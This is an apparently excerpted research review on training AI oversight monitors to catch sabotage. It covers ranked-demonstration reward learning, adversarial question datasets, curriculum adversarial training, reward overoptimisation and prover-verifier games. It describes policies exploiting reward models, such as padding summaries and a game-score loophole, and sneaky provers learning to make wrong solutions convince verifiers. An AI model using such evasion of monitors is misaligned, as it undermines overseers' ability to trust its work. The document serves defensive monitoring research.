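The best-known experiments come from robotics and video games. Researchers in these fields often infer a reward function from demonstrations of a task, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual approach looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are nearly the best possible behaviour, so an agent trained on that reward seldom does much better than the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown,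 Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that gets past this limit by using demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward r(s) to every state s, such as a screen of a game, and the total for a demonstration τ is R(τ) = Σ r(s). Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the totals of each ranked pair, which pushes the better demonstration's total above the worse one's. An agent then learns the task by maximising this reward.

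They tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they took twelve demonstrations from a partly trained agent at successive stages of its training, and hid the score on the screen. To get enough data, they compared thousands of short clips from these demonstrations. The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In the best of three training runs, it scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 84. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The reward learned for Pong was higher for long games without a clear winner, although the agent still slightly outscored the demonstrations.

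T-REX did not need perfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. For the Atari demonstrations, the researchers also replaced the true rankings with the judgements of paid workers, who were right for 63% to 88% of pairs depending on the game. The agent still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) then removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, trains a program to imitate the demonstrator, then runs it with a share of its actions replaced by random ones. The Atari experiments used shares of 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with twenty runs at each level. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse play, ranks the runs accordingly and passes them to T-REX. A feature that becomes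 more common with noise probably indicates worse play, and one that is equally common at every level probably doesn't matter.

The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. The success in Q\*bert is doubtful as a sign of good judgement, because the agent scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Without Q\*bert, the average improvement across the Atari games was 39%.

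They also showed mathematically why rankings help. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each ranked pair rules out all the weightings that would put the pair in the wrong order. A randomly chosen comparison removes half of the remaining possibilities on average, so removing x% of them takes about

k = log₂ [1 / (1 − x/100)]

comparisons, or seven for 99%. Real comparisons are not random in this sense. Pairs that differ only in the amount of noise probably rule out many of the same weightings, so a team would need more of them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds the objection that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks, in which case some of the automatic rankings would be wrong.

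*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) applies the same idea to language models. The researchers trained a reward model on answers from models of different sizes with different prompts. They assumed that larger models and longer prompts gave better answers, and ranked five answers to each question on that basis. Some of these rankings were wrong, which made training unstable, so the researchers filtered the data and kept 13,000 comparisons.

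In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained policies on pairs of answers that both came from weaker models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. A small Llama model averaged 57.8 on eight benchmarks before this training. Its average fell to 54.0 when it learned to imitate the better answer in each pair, but rose to 59.0 when it learned to prefer the better answer to the worse one.

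In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took a Llama model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings ranked above one with two. The model then wrote 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. This counted as an improvement because they had deliberately made the number of headings the measure of quality. But the model would have learned the same pattern if good answers had merely happened to have more headings than bad ones.

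This argument applies less directly to adversaries. T-REX and D-REX grade examples by how good the behaviour is, whereas a set of sabotage examples is graded by how hard the sabotage is to catch, and expertly hidden sabotage is no better than crude sabotage. A team that ranked honest work above expert sabotage and expert sabotage above crude sabotage would teach its reward model to give concealment a higher score. It could instead rank examples by the harm they do, for instance by adding one, two or four faults to the same program, or pair every bad example with honest work and leave the bad ones unranked against each other. Without a ranking, the remaining reasons to include weak adversaries are coverage, learnability and retention.

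### Questions written to beat three reading models

The most informative experiment on mixing weak and strong adversaries comes from reading comprehension. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid people to write questions about short passages. Each answer had to be a phrase from the passage. The writer marked the right answer and then saw a reading model's answer. The question entered the dataset only if the model got it wrong.

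They repeated this with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions. Writers beat BiDAF on 59% of their attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%. For each model, they collected 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The writers came from the same pool of workers throughout, so a question's grade is the strength of the model it beat. The three sets of questions correspond to sabotage that got past a weak, a medium and a strong monitor.

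The researchers then trained new copies of the models on different combinations of the data and measured F1, the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the right one, on a scale from 0 to 100. RoBERTa's results are averages of ten runs:

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
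| 10,000 ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 that beat BiDAF (weak) | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 that beat BERT (middle) | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 that beat RoBERTa (strong) | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All 87,599 ordinary | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All ordinary + weak | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| All ordinary + middle | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| All ordinary + strong | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
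| All ordinary + all three | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

On the hardest questions, data from the weak model was almost as useful as data from the strong one. F1 rose from 22.1 to 39.9 with the weak model's data and to 41.0 with the strong model's, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. BERT did best on these questions after training on the weak model's data, scoring 42.5, compared with 41.2 after training on the strong model's. Similarly, the malware detector trained only on small alterations resisted larger ones.

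The model trained on the strongest set alone did worse on easier questions. Its F1 on ordinary questions dropped from 82.8 to 72.1, and its F1 on the questions BiDAF got wrong was 57.1, seven points lower than after training on the weak model's data. A model trained on the hardest cases therefore does not necessarily handle easier ones just as well. Every copy started from the same pretrained model, so the gap reflects what the model didn't learn from the hard questions rather than the loss of an earlier skill.

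Adding the ordinary data removed this disadvantage. RoBERTa trained on the ordinary and the strongest questions scored 86.5 on ordinary questions and 70.6 on those that beat BiDAF, slightly better than when the weak model's questions replaced the strongest ones. If a team can add only one adversarial set to plentiful ordinary data, these results favour the strongest. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the strongest set overfits to its peculiarities, and that adding many ordinary questions prevents this.

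Pooling all the adversarial questions gave the best result on every test set and raised F1 on the hardest questions from 45.9 to 52.7. But the pool contained 30,000 adversarial questions, while each of the other combinations contained only 10,000. More data usually helps, whatever the strength of the adversary, so the 6.8-point gain may come entirely from the pool's size. The researchers did not train on 30,000 questions from the strongest set or on a mixed set of 10,000, either of which would have helped separate the effect of mixing from the effect of size.

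Label quality may also have differed between the grades. In the validation and test sets, other workers could not confirm the answer to 12% of the questions that beat BiDAF and 17% of those that beat RoBERTa. The researchers removed these questions from the two sets but did not check the training questions this way. Bad questions may therefore partly explain why the training set collected against RoBERTa appeared weak. A company that collects examples of sabotage from experts would run the same risk if its reviewers couldn't confirm the subtlest ones.

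The sets also contained different kinds of question. In a sample of 100 questions from each, 11% of those that beat BiDAF asked for a comparison, compared with 1% of those that beat BERT and 3% of those that beat RoBERTa. On a separate test set in which 60% of questions asked for comparisons, RoBERTa scored 55.4 after training on the weak model's data and 51.2 after training on the strong model's. This is good evidence for coverage, since a weak opponent has failings that a stronger one lacks, and the examples that exploit them can be useful later.

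BiDAF, the weakest learner, gained very little from adversarial data. Its F1 on the hardest questions was 13.5 after training on ordinary data and between 13.5 and 16.0 after training on any of the three adversarial sets, while its F1 on ordinary questions fell from 54.3 to about 20. BiDAF is an older type of network without the extensive pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa, so it had to learn more from its 10,000 training examples. Even on ordinary questions, it scored almost 30 points below the other two after the same amount of training. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that the harder questions have a structure that BERT and RoBERTa can learn but BiDAF can't. When they trained BiDAF on all the ordinary data plus the three adversarial sets, it reached 27.4 on the hardest questions and lost nothing on ordinary ones. A small monitor may likewise need far more ordinary data before hard examples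 help it, and may never benefit as much as a large one.

The reading comprehension experiment resembles oversight because people searched for a model's weaknesses and researchers then trained new models on what they found. But every question in the experiment had an answer to find, whereas a monitor has to decide whether a transcript contains any misbehaviour. The F1 score therefore doesn't measure false alarms. A saboteur also tries to make its work look honest, while the difficult questions weren't disguised as easy ones. The experiment supports the idea that data from a weak opponent can remain useful against a stronger one, but it doesn't show how many saboteurs a monitor would catch.

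### Comparisons at equal size

A few recent studies vary the quality of bad examples while keeping their number fixed, though most train a policy instead of an overseer. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) come closest to testing strongest-only training against a mixture. They trained two small Llama chat models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt and measured its difficulty by the share that were harmful. They then trained one version of each model on the hardest half of the usable prompts and another on a random half, which included many easy ones. Both versions also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

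Training on the hardest half gave better protection than training on the random half. Jailbreaks succeeded 5.1% of the time rather than 7.9% on the larger model, and 3.4% rather than 6.8% on the smaller one. But the models trained on the hardest half also refused more harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, which is the equivalent of raising more false alarms. The larger model refused 49% of these prompts rather than 30%, and the smaller one 66% rather than 52%. The models may have learned from the hard prompts to recognise jailbreaks better or simply to refuse more often, and only a comparison at the same refusal rate could show which.

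Including the harmless look-alikes in training made a larger difference than the choice of half. Models trained without them refused 74–94% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, whichever half they had trained on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a related finding for classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous chemistry. The classifiers did clearly worse when their training data left out harmless chemistry, harmless material on other subjects or harmful material on other subjects.

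The share of good examples also matters for reward models. Shum and colleagues kept the total number of transcripts fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. When the ratio went from two successes per failure to eight failures per success, the AUROC on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash fell from 0.805 to 0.778, and the average gap between the predicted and actual chance of success rose from 0.08 to 0.35. A team that adds several grades of sabotage without adding honest transcripts could therefore get badly miscalibrated scores, even if the monitor's ranking hardly changes.

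Evidence is mixed on how the quality of the bad examples affects training. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two kinds of bad answer for training a reasoning model, using the same 16,254 prompts and the same good answers. Adding bad answers that had earned a small partial reward of 0.1 improved average performance by 1.64 points, while adding answers that had earned nothing improved it by 0.03. Each result comes from a single training run. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports an experiment that paired the best answer to each prompt with rejected answers of varying quality. Performance neither rose nor fell steadily with the quality of the rejected answer.

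These results are a reason to doubt the value of the very worst examples, at least for training policies, but they do not settle how a monitor's training examples should be divided among the higher grades. Kirchner and colleagues mixed solutions from several adversaries when training their verifiers, and work on reward models retrained in rounds includes mixtures matched for size, but neither isolates the effect of adding weak adversaries to strong ones. The company could test this by training one monitor on 10,000 expert examples, another on 10,000 spread across the grades and a third on 10,000 crude ones, all with the same honest transcripts. It would then compare their catch rates at the same false-alarm rate, on crude sabotage and on sabotage from a stronger adversary kept out of training. Expert examples would account for most of the cost, so the company could also compare monitors trained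 on equal budgets, where the mixture would have more examples than the expert set.

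## Whether the order from weak to strong matters

A team with 9,000 crude and 1,000 expert examples of sabotage has to choose the order in which to train its monitor on them. It could shuffle all 10,000, start with the crude ones or start with the expert ones. The data are the same each time, so any difference between the resulting monitors comes from the order or from chance. Order can matter because each batch changes the network a little, and later batches can undo what the network learned from earlier ones.

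Many published comparisons change the training data and its order at the same time. A run that goes from weak attacks to strong ones includes weak attacks that a run on strong attacks alone does not. If the first run does better, the improvement may come from including weak attacks at all rather than from putting them first.

### Lessons of increasing strength

The best-known experiments come from image classification. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the network's loss, then recalculates the direction and repeats. The total change to any pixel stays within a fixed limit. Standard adversarial training, which follows the min-max objective, uses this attack at one strength throughout.

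In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) instead raised the number of attack steps as training went on. With more steps, an attack can change the image more precisely, but the limit on how much each pixel can change stays the same. Lesson 0 used unaltered images, lesson 1 used a one-step attack, and each later lesson added a step. The last lesson used seven steps on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ten on SVHN (images of house numbers). After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they measured the share of validation images that the network classified correctly under every attack strength used so far. Once this share had not risen for ten epochs, they restored the best version of the network and began the next lesson.

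As the networks trained on stronger attacks, they became less accurate against weaker ones from earlier lessons. On SVHN, one network classified almost 100% of images correctly under six-step attacks after lesson 7, but less than 10% after lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from every strength so far, a technique they call batch mixing. In lesson 3, for instance, a quarter of each batch is unaltered and the rest is split evenly between attacks of one, two and three steps.

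Mixing helped against the attack strengths used in training but not against stronger attacks, so they added quantisation, which rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels before the network classifies the image. Rounding leaves far fewer distinct altered images, so a strong attack often produces the same image as a weaker one.

They tested each network with a battery of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all of them. One of their networks gave these results on CIFAR-10:

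| Training | Correct without rounding | Correct with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength attacks only | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Curriculum, no mixing | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| All strengths mixed from the start | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Curriculum with mixing | 2.9% | 65.9% |

The complete method beat standard adversarial training by about 20 points. On unaltered images it scored 88.5%, compared with 94.3% for a network with no adversarial training. But the gain depended entirely on the rounding. Without it, the curriculum did worse than training on full-strength attacks alone, and adding a curriculum to the mixture cut accuracy from 38.7% to 2.9%.

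The last two rows come closest to a test of order because both use every strength, but in different proportions. If all eight lessons were equally long, unaltered images would make up 34% of the curriculum's training data and seven-step attacks less than 2%, whereas each strength would make up 12.5% of a constant mixture. Any difference in results could therefore come from the order or from the larger share of weak examples.

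The rounding is also a reason for caution. A rounded value does not change when a pixel changes slightly, so an attack that follows gradients can fail because it has no gradient to follow, while a better-designed attack succeeds. Cai and colleagues note that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence.

### Measuring how good each attack is

The number of steps is a rough guide to an attack's strength, because the same number can produce a nearly optimal change to one image and a poor change to another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring how much an attack could still improve. For an original image x₀, an altered image x and a limit ε on each pixel, their measure is

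c(x) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, g⟩,

where g is the gradient of the loss at x, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A value of zero means that no small further change would raise the loss.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the limit is 1 and the gradient is (3, −1). An attack has moved the first pixel by +1 and the second by +0.5. The first pixel is already at the limit in the direction that raises the loss, but the second should have moved by −1. The measure is 4 − (3 − 0.5) = 1.5, which is roughly how much the loss would rise if the attack corrected the second pixel.

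Their method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a threshold for c that falls steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs. The attack on each image stops once c drops below the threshold, or after ten steps. The training examples therefore start weak and become as strong as ten steps allow.

On a small eight-layer network, this raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 40.0% with standard adversarial training to 42.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 66.3% to 72.2%. In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the strong attacks in the first 20 epochs with single-step attacks, and the final network was more robust. They did not try putting the weak epochs at the end or scattering them through the run, so this experiment also changes both the data and the order.

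### Stopping the attack once it succeeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, questioned whether training needs worst-case examples. A full-strength attack can push a picture of a cat far into the region where the network places dogs. Fitting many such examples distorts the boundary between the classes and makes the network worse at classifying ordinary pictures.

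Friendly adversarial training aims to use the altered image with the lowest loss among those the network gets wrong by a small margin. In practice, it runs PGD and stops a set number of steps after the first misclassification. If a ten-step attack first succeeds at step 4 and is allowed one extra step, training uses the image from step 5. As the network becomes harder to fool, the attack needs more steps to succeed, so the examples grow stronger without a schedule.

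Accuracy on unaltered images kept falling with more extra steps, while robustness stopped improving after about two extra steps. Stopping early also allowed training with larger limits on how much each pixel could change. Standard adversarial training largely failed at those limits.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a large network, taking the first three rows from the experiments of Wang's group:

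| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, usual limit | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, doubled limit | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The curriculum's 20-point advantage has disappeared. Wang's group describe the method only as increasing the number of steps, so their version may have left out the rounding. That omission would fit Cai's own results. The dynamic and friendly methods gained at most about four points in robustness. With the usual limit, friendly training was no more robust than the standard method but made fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

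### Later attacks

Researchers later adopted AutoAttack, a suite of several strong attacks, as a common test. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) collected results for many methods in a table. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of standard adversarial training fell from 45.9% to 44.0%. The accuracy of a method similar to friendly training, which raises a difficulty setting as training proceeds, fell from 55.1% to 50.7%. This method lost more than twice as many points but remained 6.7 points ahead, though it used a slightly different network. The table has no AutoAttack results for the curriculum or dynamic methods, so it doesn't show whether their gains hold under that test.

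For friendly training, the table lists 53.5% under AutoAttack but 49.9% under the 20-step attack. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so accuracy should not be higher under it, and the two figures probably come from different versions of the method. The 53.5% figure fits the version that Zhang and colleagues combined with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. That version reached 53.1% without early stopping, so if the match is right, early stopping added less than half a point. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) warns that examples from friendly training and similar methods may be fitted too closely to PGD and too weak to prepare a network for AutoAttack.

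### Why an easier start might help

In their survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) write that curricula reduce overfitting to the attack used in training. Cai's group found severe overfitting when they trained a network on ten-step attacks alone. One version classified 88% of SVHN images correctly under that attack but only 5% under a 100-step attack. Their curriculum with mixing also overfitted, even though it trained on a range of strengths. Without rounding, it reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strengths used in training but less than 3% against the full battery of attacks.

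Weaker attacks are a simpler explanation than order, at least for the better results on unaltered images. All three methods use weaker attacks on average than standard adversarial training, and none of the papers compares its schedule with the same attack strengths in random order. Even that comparison would be inexact, because the attack computes each example against the current network, so the same three-step attack produces different images in epoch 5 and epoch 100. A team with a fixed collection of sabotage transcripts could test order without this problem.

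A third possibility is that easy examples guide the network towards a better solution, but evidence from ordinary training, without adversaries, suggests that they mostly make learning faster. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu (2020) tested thousands of orderings on standard benchmarks and found that random order did at least as well as easy-to-hard. The exceptions were short training runs and noisy labels, where starting with easy examples helped but starting with hard ones did not. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) shows mathematically that, for a simple network that sees each example once, a curriculum speeds up learning but barely changes the final performance. The benefit depends on the relevant signal being small amid a lot of irrelevant variation.

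These conditions fit a sabotage monitor quite well, because expert faults are small and easily mislabelled and fine-tuning runs are often short. But a large pretrained model probably needs fewer obvious cases and may gain little from starting with them. In language-model pretraining, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that a model trained on texts in order of difficulty beat one trained on the same texts in random order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula and found that the differences in training stability narrowed as models grew.

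### Tests on reward models and detectors

Lin, Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on overseers in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025). They trained reward models on pairs of answers at several levels of difficulty. For the easy pairs, they prompted a model to write one deliberately good answer and one deliberately bad one. For the hard pairs, they took two ordinary answers and had a larger model rank them. For the pairs in between, they matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one. They then trained a policy on each reward model and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to those of the original model.

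With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the policy won 93% of comparisons on harmlessness when the reward model was trained on the pairs from easy to hard. It won 86% when the stages were shuffled and 80% when they ran from hard to easy. The ranking was the same on helpfulness and summarisation, and with a smaller Gemma model. All three orders used the same data, so the order caused the difference.

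The experiment shuffled the stages rather than the individual examples, so in every version the reward model still saw one kind of pair at a time and could forget the earlier kinds. The reversed order ended with the easiest pairs, which may have weakened what the model had learned from the hard ones. The experiment shows that a bad order can do harm, but it doesn't compare staged training with training on all the pairs thoroughly mixed, which is what a team would otherwise do.

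Another of their experiments comes closer to that. It used only pairs of ordinary answers, either in no particular order or in four stages starting with the easiest pairs, those whose scores from the reward model itself were furthest apart. Averaged over the three tasks, sorting raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, 2.3 for the 8-billion Llama and 1.7 for a 32-billion Qwen model. The larger models already won about 90% of comparisons, so they had less room to improve, and some of the differences are within the variation between runs. When a separate reward model sorted the pairs for Llama instead, the win rate was lower than with unsorted pairs on two of the three tasks.

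In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) also found that training from the easiest examples to the hardest worked best on their validation set. They were training a reward model that covers 72 languages, and the other orders they tried included random shuffling and English first. They defined difficulty mainly by how consistently another model judged an example correctly, and had already removed the examples it always got right.

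In *SHE* (2025), which describes a model that judges whether products match a shopper's search, training on easier data and then harder data had almost no benefit. It gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 67.1 out of 100, compared with 66.8 for the harder data alone and 66.5 for the full data.

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, report much larger gains for detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements a language model presents as fact. They graded false answers using a fact-checking model's score for how well the source supported them, so the hardest were the most convincing. This is close to grading sabotage by subtlety. On medical questions, training with a curriculum instead of randomly selected false answers raised the F1 score of a 1-billion-parameter detector from 52.8 to 66.4 and that of a 3-billion-parameter detector from 69.4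 to 75.9.

The curriculum may have raised the smaller detector's score simply by teaching it to flag nearly every answer. That detector's accuracy was only 52.7% on a test set with about as many true answers as false ones, where flagging every answer would give an F1 score of 66.7. The larger detector's improvement is more credible because its accuracy was 78.2%. However, Pandit and colleagues describe the random version as using "arbitrary failures", so it may have used different false answers from the curriculum, as well as a different order.

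Experiments that train policies also differ on whether order affects only the speed of learning or the end result too. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), models trained on mathematics problems with a curriculum improved sooner, but all four methods reached broadly similar validation rewards by step 1,200. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which trains models to satisfy users with different preferences, reports a lasting benefit, since training on the same intermediate reward models in random order was worse throughout. This test also rearranged whole stages.

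A team that already has a graded mixture can try an easy-to-hard order with little more work than another training run. The main danger is that the monitor forgets earlier grades, which the team can limit by keeping every grade in every batch while shifting the proportions from crude towards expert. To learn whether the order helped, the team would need to train a second monitor for the same number of steps on the same total number of examples from each grade, fully shuffled.

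## The case for retraining in rounds against the newest policy

Strongest-only training, graded mixtures and curricula usually start from a fixed set of examples, so a company has to guess how skilled its future agents will be. To avoid guessing, advocates of retraining in rounds would train the monitor on examples from the current agent, then collect new examples from each later agent and retrain it. The agent may change because its developer trains it on the overseer's scores, as with a reward model, or because the company switches to a newer model.

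Under this plan, nobody has to design a range of adversaries from weak to strong. If each agent is more skilled than the last, then after five rounds the company will have examples from agents at five skill levels. It then has to decide whether to train the next monitor on all five or only on the newest.

### Why overseers go out of date

A reward model learns from pairs of answers by an initial policy, and the developer then trains that policy to earn high scores. As training goes on, the policy's answers become less like those the reward model learned from. The scores keep rising, but people rate the answers no higher, or even lower. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

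Suppose the initial policy writes summaries, and the longer ones are usually better because the short ones leave things out. A simple reward model learns to prefer longer summaries. The policy then learns to pad its summaries, and among padded summaries the shorter ones are better. Training the reward model on pairs from the padding policy would correct its preference for length, which more pairs from the initial policy would only reinforce.

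Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the problem mathematically. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from policy i, and let θᵢ be the parameters that minimise it. Then

L₂(θ₁) ≥ L₂(θ₂),

because θ₂ is by definition the best choice for policy 2. An unlimited supply of pairs from policy 1 leads to θ₁, so it can't remove the difference. The two sides would be equal if some θ matched human judgement on every possible answer, because that θ would be best for both policies. Reward models are generally too simple for that, so the best parameters depend on whose answers they have to judge.

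The problem is milder for a monitor whose scores aren't used to train the agent, because nothing pushes the agent towards the monitor's blind spots. But a new agent's transcripts will still differ from the old agent's, and the same inequality applies.

### Provers and verifiers

Prover-verifier games turn retraining in rounds into a contest between an overseer and an adversary. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced them with simple yes-or-no questions. A verifier tries to answer correctly, and a more powerful prover sends it a message arguing for "yes" whether or not that is true. One task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing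 patch, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with provers that always helped were easy to deceive.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would adapt to anything informative. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, and the prover then makes its best response, in every equilibrium a helpful prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes" and no prover can convince it of a false one. An overseer's developers are in the verifier's position, since they deploy it first and the policy adapts afterwards. They therefore need an overseer that can withstand the best response to it, and retraining in rounds is a practical way to look for one.

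Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. A single prover plays two roles, and its prompt states which one. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do so. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to half of the problems. In the first round, they all come from the base prover, the model as it was before the game.
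2. Train the prover on the other half of the problems by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's scores and the known answers to calculate rewards.
3. Replace some of the verifier's training solutions with solutions from the new prover, so that the number of solutions per problem stays the same. All earlier provers have equal shares, and half of each prover's solutions are correct.
4. Discard the trained verifier and prover, and start the next round from the original weights.

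Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. Later verifiers don't train for longer or on more solutions, so if they are harder to fool, the reason must be the new mixture of solutions or chance.

Later verifiers were harder to fool. The prover needed more and more training steps before its wrong solutions scored as well as its correct ones. The helpful and sneaky roles shared weights, which might have slowed the prover down, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers on the sneaky task alone, using three different rewards. These attackers also needed more steps against later verifiers.

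The verifier's size, measured by pretraining compute, also affected the result. After the first round, no attacker fooled a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of the five rounds. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of equal size can easily predict the verifier's mistakes, but they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause at either extreme. If their suspicion is right, a company that builds its monitor from the same model as its agent may gain less from retraining.

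The rounds also happened to produce adversaries ranging from weak to strong. One wrong solution from an early round answered a question about lemonade sales by discussing the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later one, about the cost of paint, was orderly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of cans needed from three to four. People working under a time limit also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. That result comes from a flawed pilot study in which participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected it.

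These experiments don't show whether the old provers' solutions were useful, because Kirchner and colleagues report no verifier trained on the newest prover alone. They also tuned each round's share of the mixture at one verifier size by checking whether robustness rose from round to round, so some of the improvement at that size may reflect the tuning. They used the same shares at other sizes without further tuning.

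### When the roles drift apart

How well the game worked depended on the provers' reward. The successful reward prioritized convincing the verifier. Any solution that scored below average with the verifier received −1, whether it was right or wrong, and correctness mattered only above that level. The reward that worked badly prioritized following the assigned role. A helpful prover that gave a wrong answer, or a sneaky one that gave a right answer, received a fixed penalty, and every other solution received the verifier's score. With this reward, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5.

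Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky roles had developed different writing styles. Helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier could do well in training by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. To test how distinct the styles were, they trained a very small model to tell the roles apart. With the successful reward, this model's AUROC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the alternative reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. This fits their explanation, though they say they may not have tuned the alternative well.

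A company could make the same mistake by collecting honest transcripts from its usual agent and sabotage transcripts from a specially trained one. If the saboteur comments its code differently, each new round will further train the monitor to recognise the comments. The company could check for this by training a small classifier to identify which agent produced each transcript.

In another version, the prover had no role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary training with a reward model. Each round ended once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The next verifier then trained on samples from the whole run, so every round supplied answers from before and after the prover learned to exploit the verifier. Later verifiers generally resisted this kind of optimisation for longer, but they did not always become more resistant to the two rewards designed for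 sneaky provers. Retraining in rounds may therefore protect an overseer mainly against the kinds of attack that appear in the rounds.

### A version with a translator

Training a policy to satisfy a verifier can make the policy less capable. Kirchner's helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids most of this loss by splitting the work. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. A sneaky translator is also given the correct answer, which it must avoid, and tries to make a different answer convincing.

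The verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the solver and translators came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The system with a translator answered 56.9% of test problems correctly, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score.

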